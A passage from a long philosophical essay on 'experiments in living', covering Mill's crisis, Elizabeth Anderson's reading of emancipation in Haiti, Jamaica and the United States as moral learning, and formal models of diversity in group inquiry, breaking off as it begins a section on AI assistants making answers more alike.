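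Popularity can mislead even when people choose freely. Hull House also had a coal co-operative, whose members voted to give people who bought by the basket one free basket in every six. The co-operative attracted a large membership, but it could not stay solvent on those terms and closed after its third winter. Nozick could answer that a community which can't cover its costs will eventually fail the filter. He could add that utopias are meant to be places where people want to live, so willing membership is the right measure of success.

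That is a good answer to whether a community suits its members, provided they know what else is available, but it doesn't cover what the community does to everyone else. A town that keeps its taxes low by emptying its sewage into the river may easily attract residents, and counting them won't show the harm to people downstream.

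## Emancipation as a test of moral beliefs: Elizabeth Anderson's account, 1991 to 2016

Slavery shows how badly we can misjudge an arrangement by asking only the people it suits. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has tried to work out how people learned that slavery was wrong. She pointed out that slaves fled north, while no free workers went south to be enslaved. But she began with Mill's own life.

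### Mill's breakdown

Mill's father brought him up on the theories of Jeremy Bentham, who held that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. On this view it doesn't matter in itself what people enjoy, so a good education trains a child to take pleasure in whatever makes everyone happier. In *John Stuart Mill, Stoic*, Levine quotes Mill's recollection that he found "an object in life" when he read Bentham in 1821. He wanted to reform the world and identified his own happiness entirely with doing so. According to Liberty Fund's *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he admitted that for two or three years the popular picture of a Benthamite as "a mere reasoning machine" had largely fitted him.

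In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, and was depressed for months. He began to recover when he wept at a scene in a French memoir in which a boy promises to take his dead father's place in the family. Two years later he found in Wordsworth's poems a kind of happiness that didn't depend on having something left to reform.

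Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats these years as an experiment whose result counted against Bentham's theory. Mill had the upbringing and the aim that the theory recommended, so it gave him no reason to be miserable. It also could not easily explain why poetry helped, since Bentham thought a children's game just as valuable if it gave as much pleasure. Mill's later view, that people need to find some things beautiful or noble and to cultivate their feelings for them, explained both. Anderson argues that these higher pleasures are partly recognitions of excellence. If Mill believed that he cared about humanity only because his father had trained him to, he had no reason to think humanity worth caring about, and the feeling faded.

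Anderson's test of a conception of the good has two parts. People who live by the conception must find that it gives them a compelling way to understand themselves, and it must explain their crises and help resolve them. This requires more than the preference of Mill's competent judges, which doesn't explain why one life went better than another.

A Benthamite could answer that Mill was exhausted. He had been editing Bentham's manuscripts on legal evidence into five volumes, on top of his office job. And if poetry made him happier, then by Bentham's theory he should have read it. The breakdown is good evidence against the education, but weaker evidence against the definition of happiness behind it. Mill never gave up utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though he gave feeling and culture a larger place in it.

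Mill's story also describes only one life, and he wrote it down more than twenty-five years after the events, when he already held the view it supports. Religious converts often tell similar stories, in which a new faith explains their despair and then cures it, yet different converts' faiths contradict each other.

One such convert was John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". His religion explained his earlier misery and gave him a life he found compelling, so it seems to have passed both parts of Anderson's test. Yet he commanded slave ships while deeply religious and had no scruples about it, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which describes a later lecture by Anderson. Even an honest examination of his own life would not have taught Newton what the voyage was like for the people in the hold.

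### What emancipation was supposed to test

Anderson's later work is about what people owe each other. During the nineteenth century, nearly the whole world came to believe that people have a right not to be enslaved. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know, without assuming that our present beliefs are correct, that this was learning and not just a change of mind. She looks for the answer in what happened when slavery ended. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a set of experiments in free labour.

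People at the time also described emancipation as an experiment, though they disagreed about what it tested. In 1853 the Westminster Review called the ending of slavery in Britain's colonies a "great philanthropic experiment".

Planters wanted to know whether black people would keep growing sugar without the threat of the whip. Many abolitionists hoped to prove Adam Smith's claim that free workers outperform slaves because they work in their own interest, as the historian Guelzo explains in a review of Seymour Drescher's work on abolition. They expected freed people to become a hard-working, God-fearing peasantry, by which they often meant low-paid labourers on the same plantations. Freed people generally wanted to direct their own work, farm their own land and sell whatever they didn't need. If they succeeded, sugar output might well collapse, and both planters and abolitionists would think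 the experiment had failed.

### Haiti, Jamaica and the United States

In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, began what The New York Review of Books calls the largest and most successful slave revolt in history. Two years later French officials, desperate to contain the fighting, abolished slavery there. They still wanted sugar, so they ordered workers to stay on the plantations in return for a share of the crop. Workers took Saturdays off as well as Sundays, and women objected to receiving smaller shares than men. Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who came to rule the colony, returned many estates to their old owners, used soldiers to keep people working and banned the sale of small plots.

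Later rulers tried similar policies, but people kept leaving to farm for themselves. *The Evolution of Land and Labor in the Haitian Revolution, 1791-1820* describes an irresistible change from one of the richest plantation economies in the Americas to a republic of peasant proprietors. By the mid-1820s Haiti exported almost no sugar, but it still exported about two-fifths as much coffee as in 1789, because a family could grow coffee on a small plot.

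Britain ended slavery in Jamaica more cautiously. From 1834 most former slaves became "apprentices", who had to work about forty hours a week for their old masters without pay. Only the masters received compensation. Parliament had planned six years of apprenticeship for field workers, but in 1838 Jamaica's assembly, under pressure from Britain, voted to end it after four. Many planters then charged people rent for the cottages and gardens they had used as slaves, and evicted those who would not work on the planters' terms. Thousands left to grow food in the hills or in new villages, and many women gave up field work. Within about a decade of 1834, Jamaica's sugar output had fallen by roughly half.

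The abolitionists were dismayed, because their opponents had predicted this fall. The abolitionists blamed the planters and the colonial and home governments. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, also gives the planters and the British government much of the responsibility for the end of Jamaica's plantation economy. According to History in Focus, the abolitionists' expectations had been unrealistic. Both explanations are probably right, since harsh planters drove some workers away and others would have left to farm for themselves even if the planters had been kind.

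In the United States, northern officials and investors began paying freed people to grow cotton on the captured coast of South Carolina in 1862, partly to show that freed people would grow it for pay. Many of them wanted to plant corn and potatoes first. After the Civil War, southern states passed laws that punished black people for being without work, and planters tried to keep working them in gangs under overseers. Freed people wanted their own land, but the government returned most of the land it had confiscated to its former owners. Still, freed people resisted gang work so stubbornly that many landlords let each family farm a separate plot, often for half the crop. This arrangement, called sharecropping, gave families more control over their days but left many deep in debt. By about 1880 the South was growing more cotton than before the war, though white farmers were growing much more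 of it than they used to.

### What the sugar figures measured

Many white observers, including some abolitionists, took the fall in output and the shorter hours as signs that black people were not ready for freedom. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Agnes Tam recounts that Anderson thinks these observers missed the obvious explanation. Slavery had left people poor, injured and exhausted, so it was reasonable for them to grow food, recover and spend time with their families. White observers also called black men lazy for trying to become their own bosses, even though they admired men who were.

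Suppose a woman worked sixty hours a week in the cane fields as a slave. Once free, she works there for twenty hours and spends twenty-five growing yams and corn. She works a quarter less than before and has fifteen more hours a week for herself. The planter's accounts record only her hours in the cane fields, so they show her labour falling by two thirds.

In Barbados, plantations already covered almost all of the island, so freed people had little choice but to keep working on them, and sugar output held up. The difference from Jamaica probably reflects how few alternatives Barbadians had, rather than greater fitness for freedom. If so, judging emancipation by sugar output made it look most successful where people had gained the least freedom.

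But emancipation did not go entirely well by the freed people's own standards. History in Focus reports that many former slaves in the Caribbean had hoped to become independent farmers or earn more on the plantations, but on average they did neither. Most Haitians did get land, but they lived under military rulers, and from 1825 they had to pay France an enormous indemnity for the colonists' losses. We can't tell how a country of free smallholders would have fared without that debt.

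### How freed people changed the experiment

Anderson's main finding is that freed people ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone. This claim is hard to prove because it concerns what would otherwise have happened. The best evidence is what the abolitionists had proposed.

The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet held that slavery violated universal human rights. But he imagined that slaves who were freed suddenly would form mobs, take revenge and ruin the colonies. He therefore wanted to free them over several decades, and he trusted their masters to prepare them for freedom, though he knew these masters were capable of rape and murder. Anderson contrasts this with his view that women should have equal rights immediately. She told the Prindle Institute that most Latin American countries also chose gradual emancipation,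 partly to win over the slaveholders.

Freed people obtained more than this because they refused to work as planned. Many officials took "free labour" to mean working for wages on a plantation, with a theoretical right to leave. Freed people insisted that it also meant controlling their own time and deciding which family members worked in the fields. They largely achieved this in Haiti, and even in the United States, where they won least, they ended gang labour.

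The freed people's resistance is only one possible explanation. Jamaica had empty land in the hills, and southern landlords short of cash had their own reasons to pay workers with part of the crop. Still, freed people had to choose to move to those hills, and the officials' plans had usually assumed that none would.

Anderson says only that freed people *partly* corrected racist beliefs, and even that may overstate the change in Britain. In an 1849 essay, Thomas Carlyle, whose friendship had helped Mill after his breakdown, mocked black Jamaicans as idle and said they should be forced to work. Mill replied that work was not a good in itself, so he at least understood that the dispute was about what to measure.

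### Power and moral belief

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, uses the case of American slavery to argue that the usual methods of moral philosophy are bad at correcting beliefs that suit the powerful. When abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, slaveholders accepted the rule but replied that they treated their slaves as they would wish to be treated if they were slaves.

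Anderson thinks power biases our moral beliefs because it is hard to distinguish what we want from what is right when we can make others do what we want. A slaveholder who never has to answer to his slaves can distort facts and principles without noticing. More discussion among slaveholders won't help, because they all gain from the same mistakes. Her remedy is for the people subject to this power to take part on equal terms, in ways the powerful can't ignore. She calls this contention, and it includes argument, lawsuits, strikes, escape and revolt.

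Black people's actions and arguments provided information as well as pressure. When black men fought well as soldiers, they made it harder to claim that black people were incapable of freedom. Many white abolitionists thought of slavery mainly as cruelty, which called for pity and protection, until black abolitionists told them that they wanted full legal and political rights. According to Tam's summary, slaves in both the French Caribbean and the American South ran away and broke tools until the authorities took notice of their masters' abuses, and they won rights such as Saturday afternoons off.

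The same people need a say in the experiment itself. Jamaica's apprenticeship was supposed to teach people to be free workers, but they earned no wages and had no right to leave. An apprentice's bad work was therefore poor evidence of how she would work for pay. Freed people would probably have seen this flaw at once if anyone had asked them.

Interpretations of the results were just as one-sided. According to Brown University, southern slaveholders sometimes cited Toussaint's use of forced labour as if it justified their own. The French politician Adolphe Thiers, who thought Britain had freed its slaves too soon, treated that labour regime as Toussaint's only redeeming feature. American abolitionists had their own propaganda. *Jubilee's Experiment* describes how they used the British Caribbean in the American debate over slavery, and how the freed people's daily resistance complicated the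 stories others told about them.

Anderson compares contention with a blinded drug trial, in which patients and doctors don't know who has received the real drug, so their hopes can't bias the result. She says conclusions that pass such a check deserve more confidence, though they may still be false.

Argument without contention has changed some minds. *The Quest for Free Labor* itself opens with William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder who was shaken by the philosopher Francis Wayland's argument against slavery and eventually freed his slaves. Tam gives a larger counterexample, the campaign that led Britain to abolish its slave trade in 1807. Nearly all the people who signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano were a small minority of the campaigners.

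Tam also doubts that the British public had a moral mistake to correct. She thinks most people already knew slavery was evil and went along with the trade because they thought national honour and prosperity required it. The abolitionists succeeded by persuading them that slavery betrayed British freedom. It is hard to know how many people privately disapproved of a trade they did nothing to stop. But if she is right, the campaign changed what Britons expected of each other more than it changed their moral beliefs about slavery.

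Anderson's account fits the next step better. Parliament voted to end slavery itself in 1833, soon after a large slave rising in Jamaica and the planters' brutal response to it. But experiments can correct bias even when those affected don't help to run them. Animals and infants can't organise a protest, yet many countries have laws to protect them. It is safer to say that a society is more likely to notice a wrong if the victims can object, and that it should be especially suspicious of its own judgment when they can't.

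### By whose standard?

A planter who judged emancipation by sugar output and a freed woman who judged it by her free afternoons could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it had worked. If we side with her because we already think freedom matters more than sugar, the experiment hasn't taught us that slavery was wrong.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that we can judge how people changed their minds before deciding whether their new view is correct. If they changed their minds after discovering something or removing a source of bias, we have reason to think the change was progress. Similarly, if a juror turns out to be the defendant's brother, we trust a retrial without him more than the first trial, even if we have no idea whether the defendant is guilty.

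A determined planter could reject this too, by saying that a slave's opinion of slavery matters no more than a child's opinion of bedtime. Anderson thinks right and wrong depend on the principles that people could all will together, so for her, mass resistance by slaves counts heavily against slavery from the start. Someone who believes that God assigned people to different ranks would not accept that starting point.

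Few slaveholders relied on rank alone, however, and most also insisted that their slaves were contented. Anderson observes that people who twist the facts for political reasons still take for granted deeper values that all sides share, as both sides do in American disputes about guns. A slaveholder who insists that his slaves are happy has accepted that their happiness matters, so the runaways' testimony can refute him by his own standard, though it can't refute one who says openly that he doesn't care whether they are happy.

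The objection is harder to answer in the case of white southerners. Hundreds of thousands of them fought a war to defend a slaveholding society, and many later organised, marched and killed to take back control from governments that black voters had helped to elect. If mass resistance shows that an arrangement is unacceptable, theirs seems to count against emancipation. Anderson accepts that social movements can be reactionary. She can reply that these men were defending power over others, which she argues distorts judgement. They also refused to accept for themselves the treatment they wanted for black people. This is a good reply about the 1870s, when it was clear who had power over whom, but it is harder to apply to the many disputes today in which people disagree about that.

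### Three cases around one ocean

Anderson bases a general claim about moral learning mainly on the end of slavery. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States are a small sample, and the cases weren't independent. All three had plantations on which Europeans or their descendants owned Africans and their descendants. British abolitionists had to explain away what had happened in Haiti, and Americans argued about Jamaica for decades before the Civil War.

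How much this matters depends on what the cases are supposed to prove. Some defenders of slavery said that black people could not support themselves in freedom, and one country of peasants who owned their land was enough to refute that. But showing that participation usually corrects moral bias requires many cases, including failures.

Anderson's choice of cases also involves a selection effect, because she starts with a change that everyone now regards as progress. That is a reasonable first step, just as doctors try a new test on patients they already know are ill. But doctors also have to try it on healthy people to learn how often it gives a false alarm. For Anderson's theory, this would mean looking at movements in which people with little power took part fully and still made things worse. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* adds supporting cases, from abolition to #MeToo and Black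 Lives Matter, and argues that such movements have been sources of moral inquiry as well as political change, but she too draws on movements she already considers progressive.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The historian Christopher Brown thinks that the British campaign against the slave trade might easily never have taken off. He said in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for a small group to start the campaign in the late 1780s. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, describes the result as the only successful and lasting anti-slavery movement in history. If Brown is right, we might still have slavery today had the American Revolution ended differently, and perhaps we would feel as sure of ourselves as we do now.

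This doesn't show that abolition was a mistake. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould happened to land in one of his dishes, but doctors still have good reason to trust it. Anderson doesn't think moral progress is inevitable. If the abolitionists had never met, slaves would still have run away and rebelled, so much of the evidence against slavery would have existed anyway. But too few people with power would have noticed it and acted on it.

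Contingency does weaken the argument that slavery must be wrong because almost every country has banned it. Britain pressed other governments to end the slave trade, using treaties and its navy, and European empires later imposed their own rules on much of Africa and Asia. Most of the world's bans on slavery therefore have partly shared origins and may count as only a few independent judgments.

The resistance of slaves is much more independent evidence. Slaves rebelled in Sicily in the second century BC and in southern Iraq in the ninth century AD, and runaways in seventeenth-century Brazil held out for decades in their own settlements. None of them had learned to hate slavery from British abolitionists. But not all slaves who resisted concluded that slavery was wrong for everyone. In 1739 the Maroons of Jamaica, communities founded by escaped slaves, made peace with the British by agreeing,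 among other things, to hand back future runaways. These revolts are very strong evidence that people find it intolerable to be enslaved, but finding it intolerable did not by itself stop some of them from helping to enslave others.

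## How much diversity a group needs in order to learn, 1990 to the 2020s

One trial of slavery is enough to show that it is intolerable, but most ways of life are harder to judge. A society may give up a good one after a few years of bad luck. Since 1990, philosophers have used mathematical models to work out how long a group should keep several options open before settling on one. Most of these models are about scientists choosing between theories or treatments, so whether they apply to morality is a separate question.

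### Too many chemists on one method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) invents a version of the chemical revolution. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Antoine Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two figures, and once the news has spread, every rational chemist believes the new theory. But Kitcher argues that, with the evidence so evenly balanced, anyone responsible for the whole community would want some chemists to keep working on the phlogiston theory.

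He works out the details for a simpler case, in which chemists want to know a molecule's structure. They can take X-ray photographs, or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them.

Suppose chemists can use either X-rays or toy models, and at most one of the methods can work. With unlimited staff, X-rays would have a 50 percent chance of success and toy models a 40 percent chance. Each extra chemist closes about 18 percent of the gap between a method's current chance and its limit, so each helps less than the one before. If twenty chemists all use X-rays, their chance of success is 49 percent. If ten of them build models instead, the group's chance is 78 percent, because those ten would have added only 6 percentage points to the X-ray work but add 35 by building models.

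Chemists who each choose the method more likely to succeed will never divide in this way, but ambitious chemists may. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some people will leave the crowded method to improve their own odds. In this example they would settle at twelve on X-rays and eight on models, which gives the community a 77 percent chance of success. Kitcher also finds that ambition can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people. Nobody gains by switching alone, so everyone may stay put unless the head of a laboratory moves a whole team.

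Many ways of life also need enough people to take part. One family can give up meat, but it can't try communal child care by itself. A failed trial also does more harm than it does in chemistry, because someone who spends ten years in a bad community may have brought up children there, while a chemist who spends ten years on the wrong method loses only work. Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who assigns scientists to theories, but nobody should assign families to communes because the country has too few communes.

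### Four researchers and some bad luck

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) studies people who, unlike Kitcher's chemists, change their minds as each other's results come in. He uses a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He imagines four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better. Each uses the treatment they think better, so only those who favour the new one produce any evidence about it.

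Two of the four, A and B, start out doubting the new treatment, while C and D favour it and try it. The treatment is better, but both trials go slightly badly. A result this bad has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, each bad result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66 that the treatment is better, which is odds of 1.94 to 1. Two bad results cut the odds to 0.86 to 1, or a probability of 0.46.

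| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment at the start | After two bad results | After two equally good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

After the bad results, nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again or gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. The group is locked in even though nobody is dogmatic, since all four have responded reasonably to what they know.

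If D had not heard about C's result, her confidence would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have run a second trial, with a good chance of a better result. But keeping results private also slows the spread of good ones. In the last column of the table, two good results persuade even A to try the new treatment if everyone hears of them.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. The old treatment works half the time and the new one 50.1 percent of the time, but the researchers can't rule out that the new one works only 49.9 percent of the time. In each round, each researcher uses their preferred treatment 1,000 times, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

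Zollman compared a ring, where each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. With ten researchers, the ring was slower but found the better treatment in about 97 percent of runs, compared with about 89 percent for the complete network. The wheel, a ring with one member whom everybody hears, fell in between. Bala and Goyal call such widely heard people a royal family, whose bad luck misleads the whole group at once. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people. He found that reliability fell with the number of connections, not with how unequally people shared them.

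In 2010 Zollman published a version in which researchers are unsure about both treatments, with similar results. He also found that stubbornness can help a group in the same way as isolation, because people with strong initial opinions keep testing an option after others would have dropped it. But when researchers were both stubborn and isolated, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a group needs *transient diversity*, variety that lasts long enough for the group to test its options and then gives way to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different aids to teamwork, including sparse networks and even noisy communication, work by maintaining this kind of diversity.

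The few kibbutzim that always let children sleep at home provided some of this diversity. If they had built children's houses like the rest, nobody could have compared the two arrangements within the movement.

### When hearing less helps

Communities trying out new ways of life should not necessarily avoid hearing about each other. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the group size and the new treatment's success rate in Zollman's simulations. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time instead of 50.1, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage was also small in large groups. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original 50.1 percent, the complete network was right in 99.1 percent of runs and the ring in all of them,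 but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the ring 1,977.

Isolation therefore helps only when learning is hard because the options are nearly equal, the group is small, or each batch of evidence is small. Much of the evidence about ways of life comes in small batches, such as a study of 48 infants or a comparison of 83 communes. But some differences between ways of life are large and appear quickly. Children slept so much better at home than in the children's houses that the kibbutzim had little to gain from keeping quiet about it. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model.

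Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to recommend sharing less evidence exactly when good evidence is scarce. They suggest it would be better for some people to keep exploring the less promising option while everyone reads all the results, or for the group to demand more data before it decides. For ways of life, this would mean protecting people who live unusually and publishing how they get on, which is close to what Mill wanted. They also mention simulations in which some participants try to sway the rest, where connected groups did better. This may apply to experiments in living, because founders of communities, such as Robert Owen, often have a reputation to protect.

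Philosophers have long illustrated Zollman's result with the history of stomach ulcers, which are mostly caused by a bacterium. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand people, and the usual account is that his study stopped research on the bacterial theory for decades. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the medical literature from the ten years before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the theory. They doubt that the history of science offers many other clear cases of harm from too much communication.

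The laboratory evidence is better. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews several experiments in which people searched for good solutions to a puzzle and could see some of each other's attempts. Limiting what they saw sometimes improved the group's performance by making its members try more varied solutions. Zollman adds that exploration is a public good, since one person risks trying a worse option and everyone else learns from the result. People left to themselves may therefore explore too little.

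The same review describes a problem that may matter more for ways of life, because people often see what their neighbours choose without learning how it turned out. Suppose people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. A woman fourth in line draws two blue and one red, but the three people before her have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel her evidence. She says red, and so does everyone after her who reasons the same way. A hundred announcements may then contain little more information than the first two. A custom can spread through a town in the same way, with each family taking the others' choices as a sign that they know something.

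Separate communities can preserve variety across a population even when the members of each community think alike. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups whose members differed in what they knew. In the long run, the groups did best when similar people were neighbours, because this kept the population as a whole diverse. When people differed in ability, it was better to mix them. A country of strict communities that differ from one another could therefore have more to learn from than one where every town has the same mixture of people, though people brought up in the strict communities might still prefer the mixture.

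### Does diversity beat ability?

So far diversity has meant that people try different options. Lu Hong and Scott Page studied diversity in how people think about a problem. This need not correspond to differences of race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained. Hong and Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team chosen at random could do better than a team of the best individuals.

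A small example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how a mixed team can do better than copies of its best member. A problem has four possible solutions, which score 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ann can improve a 25 to a 50 and a 75 to a 100, but she can't improve a 50. Ben can only improve a 50 to a 75, and Cara can only improve a 25 to a 50. Averaged over all four starting points, Ann reaches 75 and the others about 69, so Ann is the best individual. But a team of ten Anns that starts at 25 gets stuck at 50, while Ann and Ben together reach 100 from any starting point.

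Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that all solvers score solutions in the same way, that one solution is best and no two have the same score, and that no solver ever makes a solution worse. It also assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, but that whenever a team falls short of it, some solver in the population can make an improvement. Finally, one solver must be the best on average, and there must be unlimited copies of each. Team members take turns until none of them can improve the result. Under these conditions, there are team sizes at which a random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team made up of the best individuals from a much bigger random draw, because the random team will contain every kind of solver while the other will contain only copies of the best one.

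The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that the whole population succeeds and that copies of the best member sometimes fail, which is nearly all it concludes. Page had recommended the theorem as a guide to hiring, but employers cannot hire copies of one applicant, as the theorem's comparison requires. Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which ten random solvers beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced it, then tried teams picked to be as different from each other as possible. These teams did worse than a typical random team, so she credited Hong and Page's result to randomness instead of diversity.

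Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replies that Thompson's criticisms are mistaken or beside the point and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer defends the role of diversity in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). Romaniega sides with Thompson and shows that ability wins under different assumptions, such as a ban on copies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication of the original models, reaches the most useful conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models can't show when.

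The example of Ann and Ben still shows that people who get stuck in different places can help each other. If a commune's founders have all read the same books, they may all get stuck in the same place. But Ann and Ben agree on the scores. If Ben thought the solution that scores 75 was worse than the one that scores 50, he would never take the step that Ann needs. People who disagree about how to live often disagree about which outcomes are better.

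### Muldoon, Gaus and Jaeggi on ways of life

Ryan Muldoon worked on this kind of modelling before turning to Mill. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a field of research, some of them followers and others mavericks. They found that the mavericks stimulated the followers to do more productive work. In Mill's argument, people who live unusually have the mavericks' role.

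Many political philosophers think that a society's arrangements are justified by reasons that all its citizens can share. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living*, bases justification instead on people's ability to reject a consensus and try something else. On this view, people have reason to trust an arrangement when it has survived challenges they were free to make. Schliesser quotes Muldoon's phrase for this process, a "permanent competition of perspectives".

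This is a reasonable account of why long-standing customs deserve more trust in a free society than in a closed one, but it requires that people really be able to try alternatives. If a tenant may legally found a commune but can't afford land, the fact that he doesn't found one is not a test of private property. Some arrangements also can't be escaped privately. Abolitionists could free their own slaves, but they could not try out a country without slavery while their neighbours kept theirs.

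Muldoon's permanent competition also conflicts with Zollman's transient diversity. In Zollman's model one treatment is better for everybody, so a group that never agrees has failed. But if Mill was right that different lives suit different people, a society that settled on a single way of life would be mistaken, however carefully it had tested the options. So variety should be transient where one answer is right for everyone, as with slavery, and permanent where the answer depends on the person. Muldoon has a further reason to keep the competition open, which is that nobody knows for certain which questions belong to which group.

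In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus asks what happens when people with different perspectives search for a just society. He compares the search to exploring a landscape in which height represents justice. A society may stand on a low hill, where every small change makes it less just even though there is a mountain elsewhere. People who share one perspective can get stuck there, and someone who sees the landscape differently may find a way off.

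But a perspective, for Gaus, includes a view of which features of a society matter and how just each arrangement is. People with different perspectives are therefore exploring partly different landscapes, and an arrangement that one person ranks high may rank low for another. The more deeply they differ, the more new places they explore, but the less they can use each other's reports. Gaus calls this the fundamental diversity dilemma. He also thinks that people know much more about societies like their own than about distant ones, so they risk giving up improvements they can see for an ideal they can only guess at. He thinks they should look for rules that people with different ideals can all live under, instead of a shared ideal.

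The dilemma is real, but it is less severe when people judge particular outcomes than when they judge whole societies. A socialist and a rabbi may have such incompatible pictures of the good society that neither can learn from the other's, but they can still agree that a baby who cries all night is having a bad night, and so can learn from how each other's nurseries are run.

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi looks within ways of life for standards to judge them by. In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018 in English), she argues against the common liberal view that philosophers should leave people's ways of life alone and judge only whether they treat others justly. She treats forms of life, such as the modern family, as attempts to solve problems, which means they can fail to solve them. These problems come partly from earlier solutions and people's expectations, not just from nature. She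 draws on Hegel as well as Dewey, and judges a change partly by whether people used what they learned from the old arrangement's troubles to make the new one.

Jaeggi's approach works well for the kibbutz children's houses. Because equality was the founders' own aim, an observer does not have to decide how important it is before faulting the houses for not freeing women from child care. The approach has more trouble with arrangements that solve somebody's problem well, as slavery did for planters who wanted cheap labour. To condemn slavery, Jaeggi has to say whose problems count. She can answer that a society that ignores its members' complaints has blocked its own learning, which is close to Anderson's view, but the planters would have replied that slaves were not members.

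### What the models take for granted

If people learn about an option only by trying it, they stop getting evidence about it when nobody tries it any more, whatever they value. This result requires few other assumptions, but using the models to advise how much variety a society needs also requires an agreed payoff, fast feedback and repeatable trials, which moral inquiry usually lacks.

In Zollman's model, everybody wants patients to recover and counts recoveries in the same way. Kitcher also relies on agreement, since he assumes that everyone can tell whether a chemist's proposed structure for the molecule is right. Researchers who measured the kibbutz children's attachment and self-reliance had no such common measure, nor did the planters and freed people who judged emancipation by different results. Sharing evidence may even increase disagreement among such people, since the same findings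 can give one parent a reason to end communal sleeping and another a reason to continue it.

Whether a group can wait for a slow network to reach agreement depends on how quickly it gets feedback. If one round of learning about child rearing takes a generation of 25 years, the 20 rounds that a hundred fully connected researchers needed would last five centuries, and the ring's 1,977 rounds nearly 50,000 years. These figures assume a difference of one success in a thousand, and bigger differences would show much sooner. Even so, while a society takes a long time to agree, people go on living in the worse arrangement, and for them the slower, more reliable network may not be better.

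The researchers in Zollman's model can also give the same treatment to another thousand patients, but nobody can repeat Owen's experiment at New Harmony under the same conditions. New recruits would have heard about the first failure, and they would live under different laws and compare their lives with different wages outside. The kibbutzim came closer than most communities to repeating a trial, because more than two hundred of them tried similar arrangements at the same time. But they were far from independent of one another, so their effective sample size was much smaller than their number.

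## What AI assistants have been shown to narrow, 2023 to 2026

Shared guidance made the kibbutzim more alike, and AI assistants could do the same to far more people. Mill based his forecast that people would grow alike only on impressions, but researchers have since run experiments on AI assistants and their users.

Assistants could reduce the variety in their own answers, in what people write with their help, in what people believe, or in how people live. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order, because an assistant's answers are easier to collect than information about how people live. Less variety in one of these does not necessarily mean less in the next. For example, an Indian office worker might let an assistant write that her favourite food is pizza and still cook dal at home.

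### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. When they plotted the answers by similarity, most fell into a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

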